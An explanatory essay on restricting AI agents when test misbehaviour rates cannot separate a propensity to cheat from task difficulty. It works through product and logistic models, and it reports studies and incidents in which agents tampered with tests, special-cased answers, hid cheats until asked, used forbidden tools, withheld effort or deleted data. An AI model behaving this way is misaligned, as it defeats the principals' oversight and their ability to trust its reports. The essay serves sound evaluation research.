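# Restricting AI agents when test results cannot separate a tendency to misbehave from the difficulty of the task

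## What does someone who deploys an AI agent have to decide, and on what evidence?

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, pursues a goal over many steps, using tools to search the web, edit files, run code, send messages or make payments. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide what it may do, based partly on tests. Tests can measure how often the agent did something nobody had authorised, but this rate is hard to interpret. An agent that cheats readily but rarely gets stuck can have the same rate as one that is reluctant to cheat but gets stuck constantly, even though the two should not be given the same freedom.

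### Agents and the people who deploy them

The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and information technology regulator, IMDA, also finds no consensus. It lists common features instead: some independent planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a goal that a user has set.

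A language model on its own only returns text. In an agent, software around the model passes it information from files, web pages and messages, then turns its output into commands and runs them, so a line of output can delete a database. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) calls this software the scaffold; another common name is the harness.

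The principal is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and sets its restrictions. It may be a bank, hospital or software firm, and need not have built the model. IMDA holds both the deploying organisation and the people who oversee the agent accountable for what the agent does.

### What a principal can restrict

The bluntest restriction is to limit which tasks the agent gets. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, did this with its internal IT tickets. Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the tickets, without an engineer's involvement, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault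 and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. None of the three scores measures how often the agent gets stuck on a given type of ticket.

A principal can also limit the agent's tools, data and credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems). It can confine the agent to a sandbox, an environment where nothing the agent does affects other systems, or give it access to the organisation's own systems or to outside services. Within each system, it can let the agent only read, or also write. The usual rule is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task requires. IMDA advises principals to build such limits into the software rather than rely on telling the agent to keep away from a tool. Agents do not always follow such instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser,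 Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which an AI assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database, the live one that customers depend on, despite instructions that forbade it.

The deployer also has to decide how long a permission lasts and how long the agent works before anyone checks on it. IMDA recommends authority that expires after a set period or at the end of a session. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber-security agencies, warns about systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit a permission that should have lapsed.

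Finally, a principal can require approval for certain actions. IMDA distinguishes four arrangements: a person approves every action, only significant steps such as a payment, only critical steps and failures such as the deletion of a database, or nothing, in which case people at most audit the work afterwards. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that the choice among such arrangements is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise distinguishes what an organisation authorises from what the system could technically do. However, constant human oversight becomes impractical once many agents are running.

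The six cyber-security agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. A principal who followed this advice exactly would have little left to decide. The difficulty arises when a principal also wants agents to do harder work.

### Misbehaviour

Misbehaviour is an action the principal did not authorise, such as faking a test result or using a credential the agent was told to leave alone. The January 2026 version of IMDA's framework lists unauthorised actions separately from erroneous ones. An agent that writes faulty code has failed at the task, but it misbehaves only if it then rewrites the test to hide a fault it cannot fix.

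Real cases of agent misbehavior tend to look like shortcuts. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported in August that an agent had removed another customer from a waiting list. This accomplished what the user had asked for, but the user had not approved it and the agent could not reverse it. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, by Schneier and Raghavan, recounts a larger case, in which an OpenAI model broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of the model's hacking skill.

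Whether an action counts as misbehaviour depends on what the agent was authorised to do, so it is often impossible to tell from the action alone. For example, programmers often change tests for good reasons. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 23% of the commits (saved sets of changes) made by coding agents added or modified test files, compared with 13% of other commits. A monitor that flagged every edited test would mostly measure how much testing work the agent does.

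### Capability, propensity and difficulty

Under the definition that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young use, a model has a capability if it would usually succeed at a task when it tried. A propensity is what the model tends to do. In their example, a model that could explain how to build a biological weapon but refrains has the capability without the propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses "propensity" for any systematic tendency, from stereotyping to risk aversion, where too little of the tendency can do as much harm as too much.

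For a principal who worries about cheating, it is more useful to define an agent's propensity to misbehave narrowly, as the probability that it misbehaves when it cannot reach its goal honestly. The condition matters because an agent that can pass a test by writing correct code has little to gain from tampering with the test.

An agent's capability does not establish its propensity to misbehave. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark of coding tasks rewritten so that no honest solution exists, found that stronger models generally cheated more. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three newer Anthropic models on some of the same tasks and found no such order. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 39 of 180 runs (21.7%), while Claude Opus 5.5, the larger model, cheated in 5 of 180 (2.8%). Two results from different sets of models do not establish a trend in either direction, but they are enough to rule out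 using capability as a substitute for measuring propensity.

Task difficulty is the probability that the honest route is blocked for this agent on this kind of task, not how hard a person would find the work. A trivial repair is difficult in this sense if it needs a file that the agent cannot open, or if two requirements contradict each other. The same tasks are less difficult for a more capable agent, because it finds an honest route more often. Restrictions can make a task more difficult even when its wording stays the same, since a principal who withdraws a tool may close the only honest route.

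The difficulty of misbehaving is the probability that an attempt to misbehave fails. In half of the runs that Ghosh gave each model, the tests contradicted each other, so no single trick could satisfy them all. None of the three models passed any of these runs. This doesn't prove that the models were honest, because an agent that tried to cheat and failed would have produced the same result.

### What a test run records

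The easiest way to get evidence about an agent's behaviour is to describe a situation to the model and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that such answers are unlikely to represent what an agent built on the same model does, since the agent receives far messier information and can actually carry out the action. They call their case preliminary, but it gives a deployer some reason to prefer evidence from runs in which the agent acts.

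In a test run, the tester gives an agent a task in a controlled environment and records what happens. Ghosh ran each coding agent in a sealed container without network access. After the agent finished, the host computer re-ran the tests on a copy of the agent's files and compared the files with the originals. It also logged every tool call and counted attempts to reach the network, keeping these records where the agent could not edit them.

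Such precautions are necessary because agents do not reliably volunteer what they have done. Every cheat that Ghosh observed was a special case, meaning code that returns the one answer a failing test expects without solving the general problem. Sonnet and Opus cheated 52 times and never mentioned the special case during the task. When Ghosh asked for a final report, they and a third model named it in all 55 cases.

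Next, somebody has to decide which runs count as misbehaviour. This is easy in ImpossibleBench, because an agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating. An agent can pass ordinary tasks without cheating, so a pass alone doesn't show misbehaviour. Rabanser and colleagues list constraints, such as not exposing personal data and not carrying out destructive operations, and have a language model check each run against them. The misbehaviour rate is the share of runs with at least one violation.

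The tester has to choose how to count both the numerator and the denominator of that fraction. A language model acting as judge caught all 55 cheats in Ghosh's study, while fixed rules applied to the host's record caught 27, so a tester who relied on the rules alone would have reported about half the true rate. Sonnet cheated in 39 of its 180 runs, or 21.7%, but all 39 were among the 90 runs in which the tester had altered a single expected answer, and counting only those runs doubles the rate to 43%.

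Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that tests of propensity often report a single summary score. They point out that this score changes with the mix of situations in the test, and that when the situations vary in difficulty, it combines propensity with capability. Schneier and Raghavan go further and write that nothing yet scores whether a system does what its user meant. That seems too strong, since ImpossibleBench measures at least part of it. The objection to single scores is harder to answer, because a single score is often all that someone deploying an agent has.

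### A coding agent that misbehaved in 4% of its tests

Suppose a software company is about to deploy a coding agent. The vendor ran it 1,000 times on programming tasks and reports that it misbehaved in 40 runs (4%), for instance by altering a test it could not pass. The company has this figure and a general description of the tasks, but not the logs. It is choosing between two packages of restrictions.

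| | Narrow access | Broad access |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Small, well-described repairs in one body of code | Large changes across several systems, often with vague or conflicting requirements |
| Tools and credentials | A sandbox without network access | Internet access and a password for an internal database |
| Time unattended | One task at a time | Overnight |
| Approval | An engineer reviews every change | An engineer reviews only what goes to customers |

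Broad access is useful because it lets an agent do harder, more valuable work. But the agent also encounters more obstacles, has more ways to get around them, and works with fewer people watching.

An agent that tampers with something nearly every time it cannot pass a test honestly could still have cheated in only 4% of runs if the vendor's tasks suited it and it seldom got stuck. Its 960 clean runs would then be weak evidence of honesty, since in most of them it had no reason to cheat.

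The agent could equally be mostly honest and the vendor's tasks very hard. In that case it often got stuck, and almost every time it stopped and reported that it could not finish. The 40 bad runs would then be rare lapses under heavy pressure, and many of the 960 clean runs would be real evidence in its favour. The logs might show which account is right, if they recorded how often the agent gave up honestly. The rate of bad runs alone does not show this, and a simple formal model shows that no number of further runs, summarised in the same way, would help.

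The question matters to the company because the two accounts lead to different forecasts for the harder work. If the agent is quick to cheat, it will misbehave at almost every additional obstacle, and the rate could climb from 4% to a large share of all runs, at night and with access to a database password. Narrow access suits this agent well, because it rarely gets stuck on small repairs and so mostly does honest work. If the agent is mostly honest, the vendor's tests already blocked it about as often as the harder work will. Its rate of misbehaviour could then rise only a little even if it got stuck every time, and narrow access would give up the valuable work for a small gain in safety.

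These forecasts assume that the agent's propensity stays the same when it gets new tools and less supervision, which nobody has shown for this agent. Even if it does, the company cannot tell from the 4% whether broad access would leave the rate about the same or multiply it. The company's choice of package in the meantime should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

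## Why can a misbehaviour rate not tell propensity from difficulty?

The company choosing between narrow and broad access has a single figure, a misbehaviour rate of 4%, and two explanations for it. A small model shows why both fit. Let q be the agent's propensity to misbehave when it is stuck, and d the difficulty of the tasks, or how often they leave it stuck. If the agent never misbehaves while an honest route is open, its misbehaviour rate m is the product of the two:

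m = q × d

Suppose the agent cheats readily (q = 0.40) and the vendor's tasks blocked it a tenth of the time (d = 0.10). The product is 0.04. It is also 0.04 if the agent is mostly honest (q = 0.08) and the tasks blocked it half the time (d = 0.50).

| Expected result | Quick to cheat (q = 0.40, d = 0.10) | Mostly honest (q = 0.08, d = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs out of 1,000 in which nothing blocked the agent | 900 | 500 |
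| Runs in which it got stuck and stopped honestly | 60 | 460 |
| Runs in which it got stuck and misbehaved | 40 | 40 |
| Misbehaviour rate on new work that blocks it half the time | 20% | 4% |

The vendor reported only the 40 bad runs and the total number of runs. The company cares most about the last row, where the two explanations give figures that differ by a factor of five.

Any propensity q from 0.04 to 1 also fits the 4% rate, provided that d = 0.04 / q. At q = 1, the agent cheats every time it gets stuck but got stuck in only 4% of its runs. The rate therefore gives a lower bound on the propensity but no upper bound. Anyone who reads the 4% as the agent's propensity has assumed that d = 1, meaning that every test task was impossible. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue similarly in *Position* that treating a capability score as a measurement presupposes a theory of how the ability produces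 the answers.

The company lacks the right denominator for its misbehaviour rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of automated driving, where a count of crashes does not estimate risk until someone defines the exposure, such as the miles driven. The company knows the total number of runs, but an agent has an incentive to cheat only in the runs where it gets stuck, and nobody told the company how many of those there were.

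The product model is a simplification made for the company's problem, which no published paper appears to set out in full. The algebra and worked numbers do not come from a paper unless one is named. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) comes closest. It splits the rate at which agents overstep their limits into two factors that differ slightly from the two used here.

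### Why more runs of the same kind do not help

Collecting more data reduces sampling error but cannot separate propensity from difficulty. With 40 bad runs in 1,000, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 2.8% to 5.2%. With 4,000 bad runs in 100,000, it narrows to about 3.9% to 4.1%. Even if the true rate were known to be exactly 4%, it would still fit every propensity from 0.04 to 1.

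Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. Here the data identify m, but neither q nor d. The proof takes one line. If an agent misbehaves in k of n independent runs, the probability of that result is proportional to

(qd)^k × (1 − qd)^(n − k)

and q and d appear in it only as a product. Any two explanations with the same product therefore give every possible result exactly the same probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after seeing the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of these probabilities, and that ratio is always 1. If the company's engineers think at the outset that "mostly honest" is three times as likely as "quick to cheat", they should still think so after a thousand runs, or a million.

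The test does narrow down the possible combinations of q and d. An agent with q = 0.40 on tasks with d = 0.50 would have misbehaved in about 200 of the 1,000 runs, so the 40 bad runs almost rule out that combination. The combinations that remain plausible lie along a curve where q × d is near 4%, and the test doesn't change how likely the company thinks each of these is relative to the others.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal definition that applies here. Tests can verify a hypothesis about an agent only if no rival hypothesis would produce the same distribution of observable results. His theorem concerns agents that recognise a test and behave differently in it, which creates an ambiguity that he argues purely behavioural testing cannot remove. The ambiguity between q and d is milder. It arises even if the agent does not know it is being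 tested, but a fuller record of behaviour can resolve it. If the company had a reliable count of the runs in which the agent got stuck, it could divide 40 by that count, whether it was 100 or 500. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) contains a parallel result about people. We cannot infer how much independent judgment people hold from how often they act independently if the recording and background rates are unknown, but we could if we knew those rates.

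The company could also make its forecast without learning q. If its own work has difficulty d′, the expected rate there is q × d′, which equals 4% × (d′ / d). The company would need only the ratio d′ / d, which is how many times as often the new work will block the agent as the vendor's tasks did. A ratio of five gives a forecast of 20%, and a ratio of one leaves it at 4%. The company may have a fair idea of d′, but the vendor's general description gives too little detail about the tests to estimate d.

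### The same ambiguity on a logistic scale

Researchers who analyse such data seldom multiply probabilities. They usually work with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, because odds can grow without ever pushing a probability past 100%. A logistic model adds up terms that determine the logarithm of the odds:

log odds of misbehaviour = agent term + task term

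A misbehaviour rate of 4% means odds of 1 to 24. An agent that would misbehave 40% of the time on some reference task has odds of 2 to 3 there, and tasks that cut its odds to a sixteenth produce the 4% rate. An agent that would misbehave 8% of the time on the reference task has odds of 2 to 23, and tasks that cut its odds roughly in half produce the same rate. In natural logarithms, the agent's term and the task's term must add up to −3.18, but the rate doesn't determine how that sum is split between them. Testing more agents on more tasks doesn't help if nothing fixes the scale, because adding 1 to every agent term and subtracting 1 from every task term leaves every prediction the same. Item response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations, has the same form, with ability in place of propensity, and testers solve the problem by fixing some point on the scale in advance.

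In the product model, the misbehaviour rate can never exceed q, whereas in the logistic model it approaches 100% for any agent if the tasks are hard enough. Both models have the same ambiguity between propensity and difficulty, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, as in the logistic model.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, faced this problem when they tested 23 language models in 11 simulated work settings. When they pooled the data from about 629,000 samples, they fitted a separate baseline for every pair of model and setting, and did not try to split it into a part due to the model and a part due to the setting. They estimated how the odds of misbehaviour changed when they altered one feature, such as a conflict between the model's goal and the user's. They argue that absolute rates often fit more than one explanation. A model that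 seldom interferes with its own shutdown may have little tendency to preserve itself, or it may tend to avoid interfering with any procedure that people have set up. These explanations predict different behaviour when the threat to the model looks nothing like a shutdown. They also warn that comparing propensities between models is particularly difficult, partly because the models differ so much in capability.

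### Difficulty as pressure

In the basic model, difficulty matters because it pressures the agent to take a shortcut. This premise is plausible. Using figures from OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in, Bouke calculates that tasks no model had ever solved were 47 times as likely as other tasks to be mentioned on a message board that the agents had improvised without permission.

Since d cannot exceed 1, a principal who treats the misbehaviour rate as the propensity will either underestimate the propensity or get it right. But a principal who uses the rate to forecast behaviour on new work can err in either direction. The forecast will be too low if the new work is harder than the tests, as with the agent that goes from 4% to 20%, and too high if the new work is easier. For example, if the company's small repairs block the mostly honest agent only 5% of the time, the agent will misbehave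 in 0.4% of runs on those repairs, a tenth of the reported rate, and a company that relies on the 4% figure may restrict it unnecessarily.

Comparisons between agents have the same problem. Suppose two agents have the same propensity of 0.08, but the weaker programmer gets stuck on half of the test tasks and the stronger one on a tenth. Their misbehaviour rates will be 4% and 0.8%. A buyer who ranks them by these rates will conclude that the weaker one is five times less trustworthy, although they differ only in programming skill.

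### Failure as cover for withheld effort

For some misbehaviour, the only evidence is an unfinished task. An agent might do less than it could and then report that the task was impossible. An honest failure looks the same, so the difficulty of the task can hide the misbehaviour.

Suppose a coding agent fails 30% of its tasks. All of the failed tasks may have been too hard for it. Or only 12.5% of its tasks may have been too hard, and it withheld effort on 20% of the other 87.5%, which adds 17.5 percentage points. In 1,000 runs the company sees 300 failures in both cases, but in the second case the agent could have completed 175 of them. More generally, if h is the share of runs in which the task is too hard for the agent and w is the share of the remaining runs in which it withholds effort, the failure rate is h + (1 − h) × w. A failure rate of 30% is consistent with any w from 0 to 0.30.

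A principal who blames every failure on difficulty will here underestimate both the agent's propensity to misbehave and its capability, which is 87.5%, not 70%. The principal will then probably give the agent better tools or wider access to help it cope, which rewards an agent that misbehaves. The opposite mistake is to suspect an agent that honestly failed at a hard task, and to restrict or replace it for admitting that it could not finish.

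Economists call this the hidden-action problem. In Bengt Holmström's standard model, as *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation* (2021) describes it, the outcome depends on a worker's effort and on an outside factor, and the employer observes neither. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents and treats effort as a costly, hidden action that raises the probability of success. The present case is close to this, but the company has to work out from the failures whether the agent withheld any effort at all.

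### Misbehaviour that fails

An agent may also try to misbehave and fail. Suppose for simplicity that every run offers an occasion to misbehave, that the agent tries with probability q, and that each attempt fails with probability e. The rate of completed harm is then q × (1 − e). A rate of 2% fits an agent with q = 0.02 whose attempts always succeed (e = 0), but it also fits an agent with q = 0.40 whose attempts fail 95% of the time (e = 0.95). In 1,000 runs, both would complete about 20 harmful actions, but the first would make about 20 attempts and the second about 400.

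A principal who counts only completed harm will trust the agent too much, because a later decision may remove the obstacles that kept the harm low. If broad access includes a password that gets the agent past those obstacles, harm could rise from 2% to as much as 40% without any change in the agent. Harder tasks raise the observed rate, while harder misbehaviour lowers it. A single count of completed harm on ordinary tasks reflects q × d × (1 − e), so it cannot separate the three unknowns.

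*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when the researchers made the scenario more complex, the language model Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%. The study measured attempts and completed violations in different test conditions, so the ratio of the two figures is not an estimate of e, although Bouke treats them as counts from the same runs, which would put e at one half. Bouke's review also includes a cleaner example, in which agents attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. A tester who recorded only successes would have reported a misbehaviour rate of 12%, even though the agents attempted the action in 92% of runs.

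Bouke models an agent attempt by attempt until it finishes the task, stops safely, oversteps its limits or runs out of attempts. At each attempt, the probability of overstepping is the probability that the agent tries to, multiplied by the probability that the environment lets it. A record of blocked attempts to overstep is enough to separate these factors. If 1,000 runs contain 20 completed and 380 blocked attempts, the agent tried 400 times, so the probability that it tries is q = 400 / 1,000 = 0.40 and the probability that the environment blocks it is e = 380 / 400 = 0.95. Few testers publish such a record. Of the 102 evaluations of agents that Bouke reviewed, 11 scored blocked attempts separately and another 12 did so in part. These counts are approximate, because two people who independently coded a sample of the evaluations agreed only about three quarters of the time on whether an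 evaluation drew such distinctions.

This split does not solve the company's original problem. The probability that an agent tries to overstep depends on its inclination to do so when stuck and on how often it is stuck, so q and d are still multiplied together in one factor. To separate them, the company would have to know whether the agent had an honest route. Bouke found that 9 of 22 published incident reports did not make this clear, and that 58 of the 102 evaluations did not record safe stopping.

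### Is propensity a property of the agent?

The model makes the disputable assumption that q is a property of the agent that stays the same between the vendor's tests and the company's servers. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes a long debate in psychology and philosophy over whether people have stable characters. Situationists doubt that character explains much, and cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful. Applied to agents, the objection is that a propensity has no meaning apart from a situation. On this view, an agent cheats at some rate on a given task with given instructions, and there is no further number q for a test to measure.

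Some evidence favours the objection. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues that a profile describes a model only if it reappears when the items, framing or tasks change, and that most of what questionnaires find does not come from a trait of the model. Questionnaires are a weak guide to agents, but *PTCBENCH* (2026) measured personality in different contexts and found a similar problem. Agents and bare language models both had stable profiles under neutral conditions, but the agents' profiles shifted more, and less predictably, when the context changed.

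Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) gathered 345,667 records of agent runs by 80 models for *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, the largest study of what agents do. From a sample of these records they extracted 318 features, such as how often an agent plans or which kinds of words it uses, and subtracted the average effects of the task and of the surrounding software. They kept a feature only if it was stable within a task, if models that scored high on one task tended to score high on others, and if it distinguished between models. Only 79 features passed, about a quarter, even though a feature could pass with as little as 10% of the remaining variation lying between models. These features formed six traits, including how much a model plans and how talkative it is, but none of the six measures unauthorised action. So agents do have some stable traits, but it would be rash to assume that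 cheating is one of them.

Evidence closer to misbehaviour gives the model somewhat more support. Järviniemi and colleagues expected that giving a model a goal, or setting its goal against the users', would increase unsanctioned behaviour. When these changes clearly affected a particular model in a particular setting, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a general propensity. This is better evidence that models share a tendency to respond to goals in a certain way than that each model has a fixed level of q. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether information about propensities such as risk aversion improves predictions of which questions a model will answer correctly. On benchmarks that the predictor had not seen, the information improved predictions for 10 of 12 models, but the gain was only 0.019 on a scale where 0.5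 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

The usual reply to situationists is to include the situation in the definition of the trait. For example, someone can be reliably talkative with friends and quiet in meetings. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) examines whether the changing behaviour of language-model agents is inconsistency or the kind of adjustment that people with steady characters also make. The definition of q already includes the situation in part, since it applies only when the agent is stuck.

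This reply seems good enough for the company's purposes. The company needs the agent to behave roughly the same when stuck on the company's work as when stuck on the vendor's tests, but it doesn't need a number that describes the agent in every setting. If the agent behaves differently on the company's work, the 4% has no bearing on that work either, and a sceptic who presses the objection that far has given up on using the tests to forecast anything.

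The company cannot ignore the length of the run, because it affects the misbehaviour rate. Suppose that at each attempt on an impossible task, an agent has a 2% chance of misbehaving and a 3% chance of stopping honestly. Bouke's formula then gives a 16% chance that it misbehaves within 10 attempts, 37% within 50, and 40% with no limit. The agent is the same in each case, but a tester who allows 10 attempts will report a much lower q than a company will see when it leaves the agent running overnight. The software around the agent also affects the result. Bouke recounts a test in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 issued a command to abort its task. A misconfiguration made the command fail, and the model tried to give up seven more times. A record that showed only how the run ended would understate the model's willingness to stop.

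### Does propensity change with difficulty?

The forecasts of 20% and 4% also depend on q staying the same as tasks become harder, and there are signs that it may not. In the study of tool access, Llama 3.1 violated its instructions at an elevated rate even in the baseline scenario. Mistral 7B complied in the baseline but complied much less when the researchers made the scenario ambiguous or complex. A single number per model cannot describe this pattern, and a tester who used only the baseline would have seen nothing wrong with Mistral.

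Suppose half of the vendor's tasks were routine, and the agent got stuck on 20% of them but never cheated. The other half were demanding, and the agent got stuck 80% of the time and cheated in 10% of the runs where it got stuck. The overall misbehaviour rate is half of 0.80 × 0.10, which is again 4%. Average difficulty is 0.50, so even a company that knew the difficulty would calculate q = 0.04 / 0.50 = 0.08, although the agent's propensity is 0 on routine tasks and 0.10 on demanding ones. The company would then predict a misbehaviour rate of 0.08 × 0.80 = 6.4% on demanding tasks alone, where the true rate would be 8%. The error is modest here, but it leads the company to trust the agent too much whenever the agent is more inclined to cheat on harder tasks and the company plans to give it more of them.

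The assumption that agents misbehave only when stuck is also not quite true. Bouke judges that in three of the 22 incidents the agent could have done its task, or kept working, within its limits, though his two coders agreed on this question only 55% of the time. If an agent also misbehaves for convenience, with probability r when nothing blocks it, the rate becomes q × d + r × (1 − d). An agent with q = r = 0.04 would misbehave in 4% of runs however hard the tasks were. This is a third possible explanation of the vendor's figure, and if it is correct, the harder work would carry no extra risk per run.

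All these complications add unknowns to a problem that already had too many. The product model is the favourable case, in which each agent has one fixed propensity and each set of tasks has one fixed difficulty. Even in that case, we cannot separate propensity from difficulty using the 4% rate alone.

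## How much does difficulty change the behaviour of tested agents?

Most tested agents cheat more when a task gets harder. How much more is less clear, because few experiments changed only the difficulty. Agents also misbehaved on tasks they could have finished honestly. In some experiments, the rate of misbehaviour changed by 40 percentage points or more because of details unrelated to difficulty, such as whether the agent could still see its rules or how well the tester had hidden the answer.

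### Making the same task harder

The most direct evidence comes from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), which tested five language models on three puzzles at five levels of difficulty. For most models and puzzles, cheating rose steadily with difficulty. Wordle, where the player has to find a hidden five-letter word, allowed six guesses at the easiest level and two at the hardest. The Tower of Hanoi went from three disks to seven, and the 15-puzzle, a board of sliding tiles, was shuffled more thoroughly as difficulty rose. Agents could cheat at each puzzle by using a file that contained the solution or a bug in the source code, which they could read. Software recorded every use of either. Each model played each puzzle 10 times at each level, for 750 runs in total.

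The researchers set the difficulty themselves, so the results are evidence that difficulty causes the change in behaviour. In Tower of Hanoi, however, the harder game also gives the agent more occasions to notice the bug, because seven disks take at least 127 moves and three disks take at least 7. Wordle doesn't have this problem because its harder versions are shorter.

With only ten runs per combination, the curve for any single model is much less reliable than the pooled results, which have 150 runs per level. For example, the coding agent that is quick to cheat misbehaves in 4% of runs on the easier work and 20% on the harder work. In ten runs at each level, it would cheat 0.4 times on average at the easier level and twice at the harder one, with an 11% chance of not cheating at all at the harder level.

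Roth and colleagues write that difficulty shifts the propensity to cheat. But an agent with a fixed q, the probability that it cheats when stuck, also cheats more when it gets stuck more often, so their result doesn't show that q rises. To check, we would need the share of runs at each difficulty level in which the model could not win honestly, and their chart gives only the cheating rate.

Some of this may also not have been misbehaviour. The usual prompt told the agent that it had access to the user's files and did not forbid it to read them, and the researchers acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. In a separate experiment, they told the models to follow the rules or explicitly forbade hacks. Both instructions reduced cheating, the explicit ban by more, but neither eliminated it. A misunderstanding about what was allowed therefore explains at most part of the cheating.

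*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) varied difficulty less directly, by changing the amount of data. The researchers asked seven agents to build statistical models that predict a value from a table of numbers, and to score as high as possible on a public test set. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the public score but was useless on new data. The agents cheated in 70.7% of runs when the table had 100 rows, 52.7% when it had 10,000 and 47.9% when it had 100,000. The researchers think this is because a larger table makes the genuine pattern easier to find. However, the rate did not fall this way in one of the three kinds of task, where they think the shortcut remained the easiest way to a high score. The amount of data may therefore change how attractive the shortcut is as well as how hard the honest work is.

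### Comparing different tasks

Agents cheated at very different rates on the three kinds of task in the same benchmark. They cheated in 82.5% of runs when records from the same person or device appeared in both the training data and the test, which let them look up an answer instead of predicting it. The rate was 72.5% when the test contained near-copies of the training examples, and 16.3% when the labels were coin flips and no honest method could do better than 50%.

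The agents cheated least in the coin-flip task, where an honest improvement was impossible, but this is weaker evidence against the idea that difficulty drives cheating than it looks. The rate was low partly because of how Prasad and colleagues counted. Agents often read the test answers in this task, but under the instructions given to the two language models that judged the runs, this counted as cheating only if the final solution used the leak. A broader definition would have produced a higher rate. The two judges also disagreed more here than on the other tasks, since one found cheating in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. The tasks also offered different kinds of shortcut, so the range from 16.3% to 82.5% does not measure the effect of difficulty in either direction.

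These tasks also show a limit of the product model. In the other two kinds of task, an agent could make honest predictions but could not match the shortcut's score. If its goal is to maximise a score, there is always a better score to aim for, so it is unclear whether the honest route is open or blocked. The definition of difficulty works best when a task has a definite end, as most of the company's programming tasks do, because their tests either pass or fail.

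*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) compared 20 programming tasks, each a change to a large open-source project such as the Linux kernel. Eight models, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, attempted the tasks, with three runs per task. The projects had adopted these changes long before, so an agent could try to find the finished fix instead of working it out. Gui removed later versions of the code from the agents' environment and cut off the network, so no search could succeed. Gui therefore counted attempts to find the fix, and this count is easier to interpret than a count of successful cheats.

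Nearly every model searched for the fix on some tasks. In the records, models typically tried to solve the task honestly first and started searching when they stopped making progress. No model searched when the task was to correct an email address in a copyright notice or to add a short label to the description of an image format. This fits the idea that agents look for a shortcut when they are stuck.

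The evidence is still a correlation, because Gui compared different tasks and did not make any of them harder. The measure of difficulty, the spread of a model's scores over repeated attempts, is also odd. The spread is large when the model sometimes succeeds and zero when it always fails, so an impossible task would look as easy as a trivial one. Some tasks also give an agent legitimate reasons to inspect its environment. All eight models inspected the installed software packages when asked to repair a faulty build configuration, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering. The order of events within the runs is better evidence for a causal link than the comparison between tasks.

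### Pressure without a change in difficulty

A deadline or a threat gives an agent more reason to finish a task but does not make the task harder. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave each agent a permitted tool and a forbidden tool that could do the same job, with a warning about the harm the forbidden one would cause. The permitted tool always returned an error, and the agent was told that this was not its fault. The test then sent up to twelve increasingly urgent messages about, for example, a shortage of time or money.

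Difficulty is fixed at its maximum in this design, so the results concern propensity alone. The four models the researchers highlight chose the forbidden tool more often under high pressure than under none, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0%. The stronger messages came later in the run, after the permitted tool had failed more times, so the effects of pressure and repeated failure are mixed. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the forbidden tool had an alarming name and 59.3% when it had a harmless one, although the tool's function and the warning were the same. Even for an agent that is always stuck, q can therefore change almost fourfold with a detail unrelated to the task.

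Other researchers found much weaker effects of pressure. When Roth and colleagues told models they would be replaced if they lost a game, cheating changed little, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less. Pressure may matter mainly when an agent has no honest way to respond to it, which could explain the discrepancy. Testing this would require applying the same pressure to solvable and unsolvable versions of the same tasks, which neither team did.

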